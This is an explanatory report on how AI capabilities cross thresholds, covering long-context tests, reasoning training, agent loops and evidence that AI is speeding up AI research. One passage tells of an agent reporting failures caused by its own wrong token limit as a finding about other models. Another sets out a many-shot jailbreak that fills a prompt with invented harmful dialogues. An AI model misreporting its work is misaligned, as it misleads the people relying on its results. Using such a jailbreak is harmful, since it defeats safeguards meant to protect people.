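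NoLiMa, a 2025 test from Adobe Research, prevents models from finding answers by matching words. The text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the model must infer from this who has been to Dresden. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models tested scored less than half as well as on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99% to 70%.

The third test, multi-round retrieval (MRCR), gives the model a long conversation in which the user makes nearly the same request several times, such as asking for a poem on the same subject. The model then has to reproduce one particular response, such as the second poem. The task gets harder as the number of similar requests grows. Yen and colleagues used four, and the score of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B fell from 75% at 8,000 tokens to 20% at 128,000. Models with the same size context window can also score very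 differently. In a comparison at a million tokens in *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 stayed above 70%, while Gemini 3 Pro reached 24.5%.

By late 2026, the best models had nearly mastered simple retrieval, and researchers had moved on to tasks whose answer isn't written anywhere in the text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that several leading models do well on its basic tasks at 128,000 tokens, but their scores fall sharply as the questions get harder. *ATLAS* (2026) compares 26 models at eight context lengths, up to a million tokens.

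Yen and colleagues tested 30 models on two such abilities: keeping track of a changing state, such as which cup hides a ball after thousands of swaps, and learning a pattern, such as a chess player's style, from many past games. With 512,000 tokens of input, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google found facts almost perfectly, but on three of the tracking tasks they often did no better than a naive guess. Some open-weight models' scores fell by as much as 80% as the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

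These results exaggerate the practical problem, because the researchers told models not to use code. An agent could track the cups with a few lines of Python. Some reasoning models also used up their allowance of 16,000 extra tokens by working through the swaps one by one. The weakness matters more where no simple program can do the tracking, as in a long negotiation.

### What longer context unlocked

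A model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. GPT-3's context window could hold at most a few dozen short examples. In 2024, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples and found large gains on translation, mathematics and other tasks.

The same year, researchers at Anthropic showed that longer prompts also made a new attack possible. They filled a prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then ended it with a real harmful question. The attack failed with five dialogues and worked consistently with 256, and its success rate rose smoothly as dialogues were added. It became practical once the context window was long enough to hold the dialogues, even without any improvement in the models' skill at harmful tasks.

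Google's best-known demonstration of long context used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book of about 500 pages, a word list and some 400 translated sentences, about 250,000 tokens in all. The model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material, but did clearly worse than the person when translating into English. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that models learned mostly from the book's translated example sentences and hardly at all from its grammar explanations.

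Agents seldom need to read a whole program to repair it, though reading whole code bases is another common argument for long windows. A million tokens hold about 100,000 lines of code, at Epoch AI's estimate of ten tokens per line. When Belcak and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, it solved 70% of them by opening only the files it chose. In the typical task, its full history reached just 32,000 tokens.

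Long tasks fill the context window because each action and its result add to the history. A larger window doesn't guarantee that the model stays on task. In Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a small vending-machine business, some models lost large sums well before their windows were full.

### Doing without a long window

A program can give a model access to far more text than its context window holds. A retrieval system searches a collection and puts only the relevant passages into the prompt. An agent can also summarise its history when the window fills up and continue from the summary, or write notes to a file and read them later.

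Belcak and colleagues compared these methods with keeping everything in context. In one version, the agent wrote a summary whenever its history passed a limit. In a more extreme version, it started afresh after every action, with only the task and a short account of its progress.

| Model and test | Full history | Best summary setting | Fresh start after each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 74.8% | 70.2% |
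| Claude Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.2% | 52.8% | 51.8% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 88.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 87.6% | 88.8% | 84.3% |

The summary column overstates typical performance because it shows the best of four settings. But even the agents that started afresh lost at most 3.3 points. The experiment's main weakness is its short tasks. Half of the full histories were under about 32,000 tokens, so the results provide little evidence about a project that lasts for weeks and depends on a decision from the first day.

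Summaries lose information, and Belcak and colleagues give an example where this must cause failure. If an agent sees a long series of coin tosses and later needs the result of one of them, no short summary will be enough. Their solution is to save the complete record in a file that the agent can search.

Across seven tests, GPT 5.6 Sol scored 1 to 31 percentage points higher when it could read long documents selectively from files than when it received the whole text at once. Opus 4.5's scores changed by −0.4 to +40 points, though some of the texts were too long to fit in its 200,000-token window.

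Selective reading should work worst when the answer depends on every part of a text, as in counting how many of ten thousand reviews are hostile. Even then, a model can divide the work. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) trained a small Qwen model to call copies of itself on parts of a document, with each copy seeing only 8,000 tokens. For documents longer than 40,000 tokens, the system matched GPT-5.4, which had a million-token window, on a test that required combining information from the whole text.

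### A threshold or a slope?

For any one document, the window is a hard threshold, because the text either fits or it doesn't. The Kalamang material was too long for Claude 2.1 but took up only a quarter of Gemini 1.5 Pro's window. But documents vary in length, so the share of tasks within reach rises gradually as windows grow. Effective length makes the change even more gradual, because accuracy usually declines slowly as inputs get longer.

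Agents do seem to need a minimum context length. Those that started with a fresh context after each action typically needed 7,000 to 9,000 tokens for their instructions, notes and latest result, and up to 37,000 in the hardest cases. GPT-3's window was too small for this. GPT-4's was nearly large enough in 2023, but it was still a poor agent, because agents also needed better reasoning and tool use. Beyond a few tens of thousands of tokens, a longer window mostly makes work more convenient. The most plausible threshold in context length is therefore one that models passed years ago, with windows a small fraction of today's size.

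The advertised window is therefore a poor warning sign. An agency that tracked it in April 2025 would have worried about Llama 4 Scout and overlooked o3. A legal limit on window length would also achieve little, because Sandlund, working alone, enabled an existing model to handle long documents without lengthening its window.

### Long context as a substitute for continual learning

People get better at a job over months, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so it starts each new conversation without the experience of earlier ones. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* argues that a long enough context window could supply much of this missing ability, known as continual learning. The model would keep its past work in context and learn from it as it learns from examples in a prompt.

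How much experience fits in a context window depends on how it is recorded. Epoch AI assumes two screenshots a second at 250 tokens each, or about 100,000 tokens a day for text and speech alone.

| Context window (tokens) | Experience as screenshots | Experience as text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33 minutes | 10 days |
| 10 million | 5.6 hours | 100 days |
| 10 billion | 8 months | 270 years |

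If text is enough, a year of work would fit in a window of about 35 million tokens, less than ten times the length of Savant's. A year of screenshots would take billions of tokens. With Llama 3.1 70B's design, ten billion tokens would take up 3.3 petabytes, the memory of about 41,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so using screenshots depends on kinds of attention that need much less memory.

Storing a long record may be easier than learning from it. Much of what an experienced worker knows is hard to put into words, and a written record may leave it out. Epoch AI replies that a model could use idle time to condense its experience into a more useful form, which need not be ordinary text. The pattern-learning results from Yen and colleagues are a more direct problem. More examples should make a pattern easier to learn, but while some models improved at first as the input grew, most then got worse. A model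 that learns less from a thousand past cases than from a hundred can't yet turn a long record into expertise.

If developers solve this, a model could gain abilities after release, without further training, that no earlier test had found. Two copies of the same model could also differ in what they can do, depending on the work each had done. Safety testers would then have to examine models with months of experience in their context, as well as newly released ones.

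## Reasoning and tool use: how models became agents

Long context lets a model keep a record of its work, but an agent must also plan its next step, use tools and notice its own mistakes. In 2023, language models could write short programs, but a person usually had to run the code, paste the error message back and ask for a correction. By the end of 2025, models could run and correct their own code, sometimes working for hours. They gained this ability mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and harnesses that let them act and see the result. Both work best where a computer can check whether a result is right.

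### Training on answers that a computer can check

Developers start with a model that can already predict text and follow instructions. They then collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics or coding tasks with tests. One round of training goes like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives the attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
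3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more likely and those in the other attempts less likely.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek described a method of this kind when it released its R1 model in January 2025. It gives each attempt a score called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

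If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody has to grade the reasoning. Habits such as double-checking a result become more common if attempts that include them succeed more often. During this training, an experimental version of R1 improved from 16% to 71% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

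The formula also shows why the training can seem to start working suddenly. If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, given 16 attempts at each problem, will solve fewer than 2% of the problems even once. With a 10% chance per attempt, it will solve 81% of them at least once. Progress can therefore be very slow until the model succeeds occasionally, and much faster afterwards. Developers can soften this threshold by starting with easier problems or rewarding partial progress.

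### More computation for each answer

A transformer does a limited amount of sequential work for each token, so it can work through more steps if it writes more tokens before answering. Developers can also have the model attempt a problem many times and then choose among the answers. OpenAI reported the effect of both methods on AIME scores when it announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024.

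| Model and method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 12% |
| o1, one attempt | 74% |
| o1, most common of 64 answers | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 answers as ranked by a scoring model | 93% |

Making a thousand attempts used about a thousand times as much computation as making one, and removed about three quarters of the remaining errors. OpenAI's charts showed accuracy rising roughly with the logarithm of computation, so each further gain of the same size requires several times as much computation as the last.

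Choosing the most common answer helps only if the model tends to be right. If all its wrong attempts give the same answer, taking the majority of 25 attempts raises 60% accuracy to 85% but lowers 40% accuracy to 15%. Reliably checking each answer works much better. A model that is right only 10% of the time has an 88% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 20 attempts, and the check can pick it out.

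Attackers who can check their results and retry have the same advantage, so safety testers need to measure how the success rate rises with the budget and judge how much an attacker would spend.

Newer models can also do more in less time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. An amount of time that was too short for one model to complete a dangerous task may be enough for the next model.

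### The agent loop

Van Duijn and colleagues explain that an agent uses feedback from its actions to adapt what it does next. Suppose an online shop charges some customers tax twice, and its owner asks a coding agent to fix this.

1. Plan: The harness sends the model the complaint and a list of tools. The model decides to find the code that calculates tax, and writes a request to search the files.
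2. Act: The harness runs the search. The model cannot do this itself, because all it produces is text.
3. Read the result: The harness adds the search results to the model's context and calls it again. The model finds two functions that each add tax, and asks the harness to delete one and run the shop's tests.
4. Correct: A test of the invoices now fails, because they relied on the deleted function. The model restores it, changes the checkout page instead and runs the tests again. They pass, so it stops.

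A long task may take hundreds of passes through this loop. Developers can train the model on the whole loop with the same kind of reinforcement learning, rewarding it at the end if the tests pass. This lets the model practise using tools and recovering from mistakes, which ordinary text rarely shows step by step.

Agents can now work for weeks without human help. In MirrorCode, the test in which a model rebuilds existing software, an AI worked on one of the largest tasks for 19 days, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The run cost $2,600, or about $140 a day. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall result, solving 56% of the tasks.

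MirrorCode suits agents unusually well because the agent can compare its program with the original and see where they differ. Checking results helps much less when a mistake doesn't show in them. A test may pass for the wrong reason, or a chart may look fine although the numbers behind it are wrong. The agent then carries the error into later steps.

### Epoch AI's study of whether progress accelerated

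In April 2026, Epoch AI examined whether AI progress had sped up, using four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI);
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index of several mathematics tests, from school competitions to research-level problems;
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The table lists them from the slowest implied growth to the fastest.

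| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| Linear | The pace never changes |
| Reasoning split | Reasoning models and other models follow separate straight lines |
| Piecewise linear | The pace changes at most once |
| Log-augmented linear | The pace rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | The pace rises in proportion to a power of time |
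| Exponential | The pace rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | Capability becomes infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers tested each curve on data not used to fit it. For the ECI, they first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured how well each predicted later models' results. They then added models one at a time, repeating the fit and the test after each addition. Their main score was the typical size of the errors over the next six months.

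The analysis also used four versions of the data. One included only models that set a new record, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best score available on each day, one with smoothing between records and one without, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

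The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the three. In that fit, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate or whether progress was still accelerating.

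Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and does not let them use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions, which is plausible because the test removes much of the agent loop. However, the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could be hard to detect.

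Even on the other three measures, the cause is uncertain. Developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written reasoning within the same few months, so the study can't separate their effects. The measures also mostly cover mathematics and programming, where automatic checking makes this kind of training easy. MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* reports that the MIT study of workplace writing tasks found broad and gradual improvement.

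Epoch AI earlier estimated that the change came in April 2024, after which the best ECI score rose 90% faster. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September, so April seems too early if reasoning models were the cause. But when the data contain a jump, a fitted line that can only change slope tends to do so too early. The April date is therefore weak evidence that something else started the acceleration.

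### How much warning time the change could cost

The ECI scores Epoch AI published with its earlier estimate allow a rough calculation of how much of the change was a jump and how much was a faster pace. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and GPT-4.5, one of the last leading models without reasoning training, scored 137.2 in February 2025, a gain of 5.8 points a year. A straight line between the two gives 136.0 for December 2024, when OpenAI released the full version of o1. That model scored 142.3, a level the line would reach about 13 months later.

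From o1 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the best score rose by 12.7 points a year, 2.2 times the earlier pace. If a warning had come 8 points before a dangerous capability, these figures would imply the following governance times:

| Case | Governance time |
|---|---|
| Old pace | 17 months |
| Faster pace only | 7.5 months |
| Jump only | 3.6 months |
| Jump and faster pace | 1.6 months |

The jump would have taken away more time than the faster pace would. But the size of the jump is uncertain. The preview of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024 was less than a point above the line, and individual scores can be off by several points. Comparing GPT-4.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that came out three days earlier, gives a lead of about nine months instead of 13.

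The jump was also hard to predict from public benchmark scores. In June 2024, forecasters could not have fitted a separate trend for reasoning models, because no company had released such a model. The developers knew about the new training method months before the public saw its results, so an agency with access to their internal tests would have had more warning than one that relied on public benchmarks.

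Another change may have come in late 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the ECI, above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. It will take several more releases to tell whether this was a new jump, a faster pace or an error in the scores.

### Why removing the last obstacle looks like a jump

The abilities that make up an agent are what economists call complements, meaning that each is more useful when the others are present. For example, an agent needs to run code to find its mistakes and reason well to fix them.

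Suppose a task requires a model to take in the context, reason correctly, use its tools and recover from errors. If success at each part is independent, the chance of completing the whole task is the product of the four success rates. Suppose also that developers improve one ability at a time.

| Stage | Context | Reasoning | Tool use | Error recovery | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0.9% |
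| Better context | 95% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 1.7% |
| Better reasoning | 95% | 90% | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| Better tool use | 95% | 90% | 90% | 20% | 15% |
| Better error recovery | 95% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 69% |

Improving context adds less than one percentage point to the result, and improving error recovery adds 54. Error recovery would look like the breakthrough to someone who saw only the last column, because it improved last. If reasoning had improved last instead, it would have raised the result from 23% to 69% and looked like the breakthrough.

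The product cannot be higher than its smallest factor. At the fourth stage, an agent with perfect context, reasoning and tool use would still have only a 20% chance of success. Years of progress on most of the factors can therefore have little visible effect on the agent's performance.

The calculation is too simple in some ways. Good reasoning helps an agent recover from errors, so the rates are not independent. One ability can also substitute for another, as when an agent searches files that don't fit in its context. People can also supply a missing ability, as programmers did by running code themselves before agents could.

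Testers can also get early warning by supplying a model's weakest ability by hand and measuring how much the result improves. At the fourth stage in the table, a person who corrected every error would raise the success rate from 15% to 77%, which would show that error recovery was the main remaining obstacle. The test doesn't show when developers will remove that obstacle.

An agent's results can change quickly once all the skills a task requires are good enough. To win Slay the Spire, a card-based strategy computer game, an agent has to click the right things on the screen and plan over long stretches without help. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra is well past the threshold for winning at that level, with 98% of games won, but it is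 far short of matching the best human players at the highest difficulty, where it won 17% of games and they win an estimated 85%.

### Coding agents in 2025

Coding agents are the best-known case in which people felt that AI had crossed a threshold. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model, and a preview of Claude Code, a harness for programming. In November it released Claude Opus 4.5, and many programmers said they could now hand over whole tasks. Epoch AI's ECI scores show how Anthropic's best models improved between these releases.

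| Release in 2025 | Model | ECI score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.6 | 138.1 to 143.5 |
| May | Claude Opus 4 | 143.1 | 139.8 to 145.1 |
| August | Claude Opus 4.1 | 143.8 | 140.5 to 146.4 |
| September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.4 | 143.1 to 148.9 |
| November | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 146.6 to 152.6 |

The index gives little reason to think that general capability jumped in November. The last step is the largest, at 3.5 points in two months, but the ranges for the last two models overlap, and 3.5 points is only about three months of progress at that year's pace. Opus 4.5 also scored slightly below GPT-5, which came out in August.

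Programming tests show a similar pattern. In Anthropic's own tests, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, rose from 62% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 81% with Opus 4.5. The chance of solving five such problems in a row would have risen from 9% to 35%. A programmer who wanted to hand over a morning's work could see this as a new capability, although the model's failure rate had only halved.

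Programmers' impressions are unreliable evidence of how much agents help them. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, which mostly ran Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial tested experts working on familiar code with models that predate most of that year's progress, so it does not show that Opus 4.5 was unhelpful.

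Sales are better evidence that people found the agents useful. Anthropic released Claude Code to the general public in May 2025 and reported in early September that usage had grown more than tenfold in three months and that annualised revenue was over $500 million. Annualised revenue reached $1 billion in November. Use was therefore growing very fast before Opus 4.5 came out.

This pattern fits a steady rise in ability that passed different users' thresholds at different times. Revenue alone is not enough to confirm this, because it also depends on prices, marketing and how quickly companies approve new software. It also does not show how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from Claude Code itself.

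AI use kept growing in 2026. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use more than doubled and that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding rose sharply. Tests on complete jobs are more useful for measuring how much work agents finish without help, which neither trend shows.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has argued that researchers should test AI on tasks that people regularly do at work and repeat the tests as models improve. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, first tested AI agents on tasks from his own job. The agents failed every task, although Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

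In October 2026, Epoch AI extended the test to 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and experiment design. As Mantell and Stewart explain, six models each received a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would. They had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch AI graded the results against the standards it sets for its staff.

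Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of the results if an employee had submitted it. In November, Epoch AI tested six models including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These two had the highest ECI scores of any models, but none of the six met the employee standard, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

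The mistakes in the October test show where the agent loop fails. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The agent had read the result of its action but did not recognise it as a sign of its own mistake, and there was no automatic test to catch the error.

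Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. Fable 5.1, for instance, produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. The length of a task seems to matter less than whether the agent can check its work. An AI can make steady progress on rebuilding a program for 19 days, yet fail at an office task that takes a person far less time.

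A score of 65% may also understate how far the models have to go. If a task had ten independent requirements, a model that met each one 65% of the time would meet all ten in 1.3% of attempts. It would need to meet each one 93% of the time to succeed in about half its attempts. Real requirements differ in difficulty, and Hong and colleagues note that the models may have met mostly the easier ones, so the remaining third could take much longer than the first two thirds.

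The test is limited because it covers only eleven tasks at one research organisation, and because a real employee could ask questions or revise a first draft. Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and the organisation now partly automates that work. If researchers drop each task once models can do it, the average score will understate how much of the job AI has taken over.

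Agents also rarely succeed completely on a broader test, but they are improving rapidly. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human judges decide whether the work is at least as good as a professional's. When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

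The newer models also had better harnesses, so the models themselves account for only part of the gain. On the log-odds scale, going from 2.5% to 15.8% covers more than half the distance from 2.5% to 50%. If success follows an S-curve, the fastest rise in the completion rate is still to come. Clients who judge AI by how often it completes a project today may underestimate how soon it will complete many of them.

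It is less clear which obstacle is holding agents back. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, calls the latest models "jagged", meaning they are often as good as experts but far behind people in parts of many tasks. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, adds that the gaps are no longer simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe. They are also harder to test for.

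The lack of continual learning is one possible obstacle for agents. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports little evidence that models learned from earlier games when they played the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. If this is the main obstacle, removing it could improve agents' results in many jobs at about the same time. Clear improvement over repeated games would then be an early warning for those jobs, even if scores on ordinary work had barely changed.

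## When AI speeds up AI research

Most capability thresholds change what AI can do in one field, but models that help build better models bring every later threshold closer, including those in hacking and biology. Passing a threshold in AI research could therefore shorten the time available to govern many different dangers.

### Intervals that keep shrinking

Suppose the next threshold is 12 months away and each later interval is 0.7 times as long as the one before. The first four intervals would be 12, 8.4, 5.9 and 4.1 months. However many thresholds there are, they would all arrive within 12 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 40 months. Real progress would eventually reach some limit, but many thresholds could come first.

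The table shows the month in which AI reaches each threshold in this case, under steady progress, and under a pace that doubles only once, after the first threshold.

| Threshold | Steady pace | Pace doubles once | Each interval 0.7 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 24 | 18 | 20.4 |
| 3rd | 36 | 24 | 26.3 |
| 4th | 48 | 30 | 30.4 |
| 5th | 60 | 36 | 33.3 |
| 8th | 96 | 54 | 37.7 |

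Up to the fourth threshold, the last two columns differ by at most two and a half months, so it would be hard to tell which scenario is happening. The difference matters a great deal to an agency that needs five months to respond and gets its warning when AI passes the previous threshold. The agency always has six months if there is a single doubling, but if the intervals keep shrinking, it is too late for the fourth threshold and every one after that.

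### Three stages of the feedback loop

Whether the intervals keep shrinking depends on a feedback loop, which the AI forecaster Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides into three stages:

1. More capable models do more research work, which adds to the labour of human researchers.
2. More labour raises total research effort, which also depends on the computing power available for experiments.
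3. More effort produces more capable models.

AI can speed up research without making progress accelerate. With computing power held fixed, progress accelerates only if each gain in capability raises research effort by more than the next gain requires. In terms of thresholds:

next interval ÷ last interval = growth in the effort needed ÷ growth in research effort

Suppose that passing a threshold quadruples research labour. Researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, so research goes only twice as fast. The easy ideas are gone, so the next threshold takes 1.4 times as much effort as the last. The next interval is then 1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.7 times as long, as in the table.

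One objection is that the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than this. If the next threshold took 2.5 times as much effort as the last, the interval before it would be 1.25 times as long, and progress would slow even though AI had quadrupled research labour.

Limited computing power is the other main objection. Economists often model two inputs that both matter like this:

effort = labour^s × computing power^(1 − s)

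Here, s is the weight of labour. The next table shows a case where computing power stays fixed, labour quadruples, and the next threshold takes 1.4 times as much effort.

| Weight of labour (s) | Growth in effort | Next interval ÷ last interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4-fold | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.3-fold | 1.06 |

Some economists take the stronger view that extra labour achieves almost nothing once experiments are the bottleneck. A company can buy more computing power, but that takes time and money, and it would have sped up progress even without AI's help.

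### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

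METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

Part of the evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices, such as the assumed spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

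The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more experiments. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

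Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

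The assessment is good evidence that progress at Anthropic sped up, because it draws on scores from many models, including unreleased ones. It is weaker evidence about the cause. The 80% figure is a judgment by people who saw more evidence than the public can, and they call it substantially uncertain.

### A step or a steeper slope?

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in the first half of 2026, stood well above the earlier trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the gain at more than eight months of progress in two months, a jump of more than six months. It suggests the jump may be temporary. According to leaked information, the model belongs to a new tier larger than Anthropic's Opus models, so it may have used more training compute than the trend predicts. If so, later models would fall back to a slower pace as compute returned to its trend.

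This reading is defensible if one looks only at public models. As Mowshowitz explains, their scores fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace. The scores of Anthropic's newer unreleased models don't fit that pattern, because they keep rising faster than the old trend. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

The data may contain both a jump and a steeper slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the scores quite well. METR warns that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it is.

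The distinction matters most for warnings that come after the step. The hypothetical agency from the first section, for example, had 6.4 months of notice at the old pace.

| Reading of the scores | Pace compared with before | Notice before the next danger |
|---|---|---|
| Step only | 1 | 6.4 months |
| Steeper slope, all developers' models | 1.4 | 4.6 months |
| Step and steeper slope | 1.63 | 3.9 months |
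| Steeper slope only | 1.9 | 3.4 months |

An agency that needs five months would be in time only if the step was the only change. People outside the company, who see only released models, would also find that interpretation the easiest to believe.

None of these rows includes continued acceleration. The scores since October 2025 cover about a year, long enough to show that the pace changed but too short to show whether it is still rising.

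### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

AI progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If each contributed half of earlier progress and compute kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three for the speed-up to allow for uncertainty.

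Better methods require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, effort grows with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling effort takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need ever more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now multiplies labour by about ten. That would be like giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day, which is worth more than a team of ten people who have to coordinate.

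In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence, and programmers have misjudged how much AI speeds them up before.

Other estimates are lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) applied standard economic models to this figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely, but said that if it proved true, it would be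 a reason to expect advanced AI radically sooner.

The tenfold figure therefore follows from the assumptions, and nobody has measured it. It would be much smaller if computing power for experiments had also grown faster, or if AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

Davidson uses METR's findings to judge each stage of the loop:

- The first stage looks much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in research labour.
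- The second looks somewhat stronger. A doubled pace without faster growth in compute rules out the view that labour makes hardly any difference, but experiments could still become a bottleneck later. Some better methods may also work only in larger training runs, which would tie progress to the growth of compute.
- The third looks slightly stronger, because part of the recent speed-up came from progress simply being easier than expected, as with reinforcement learning.

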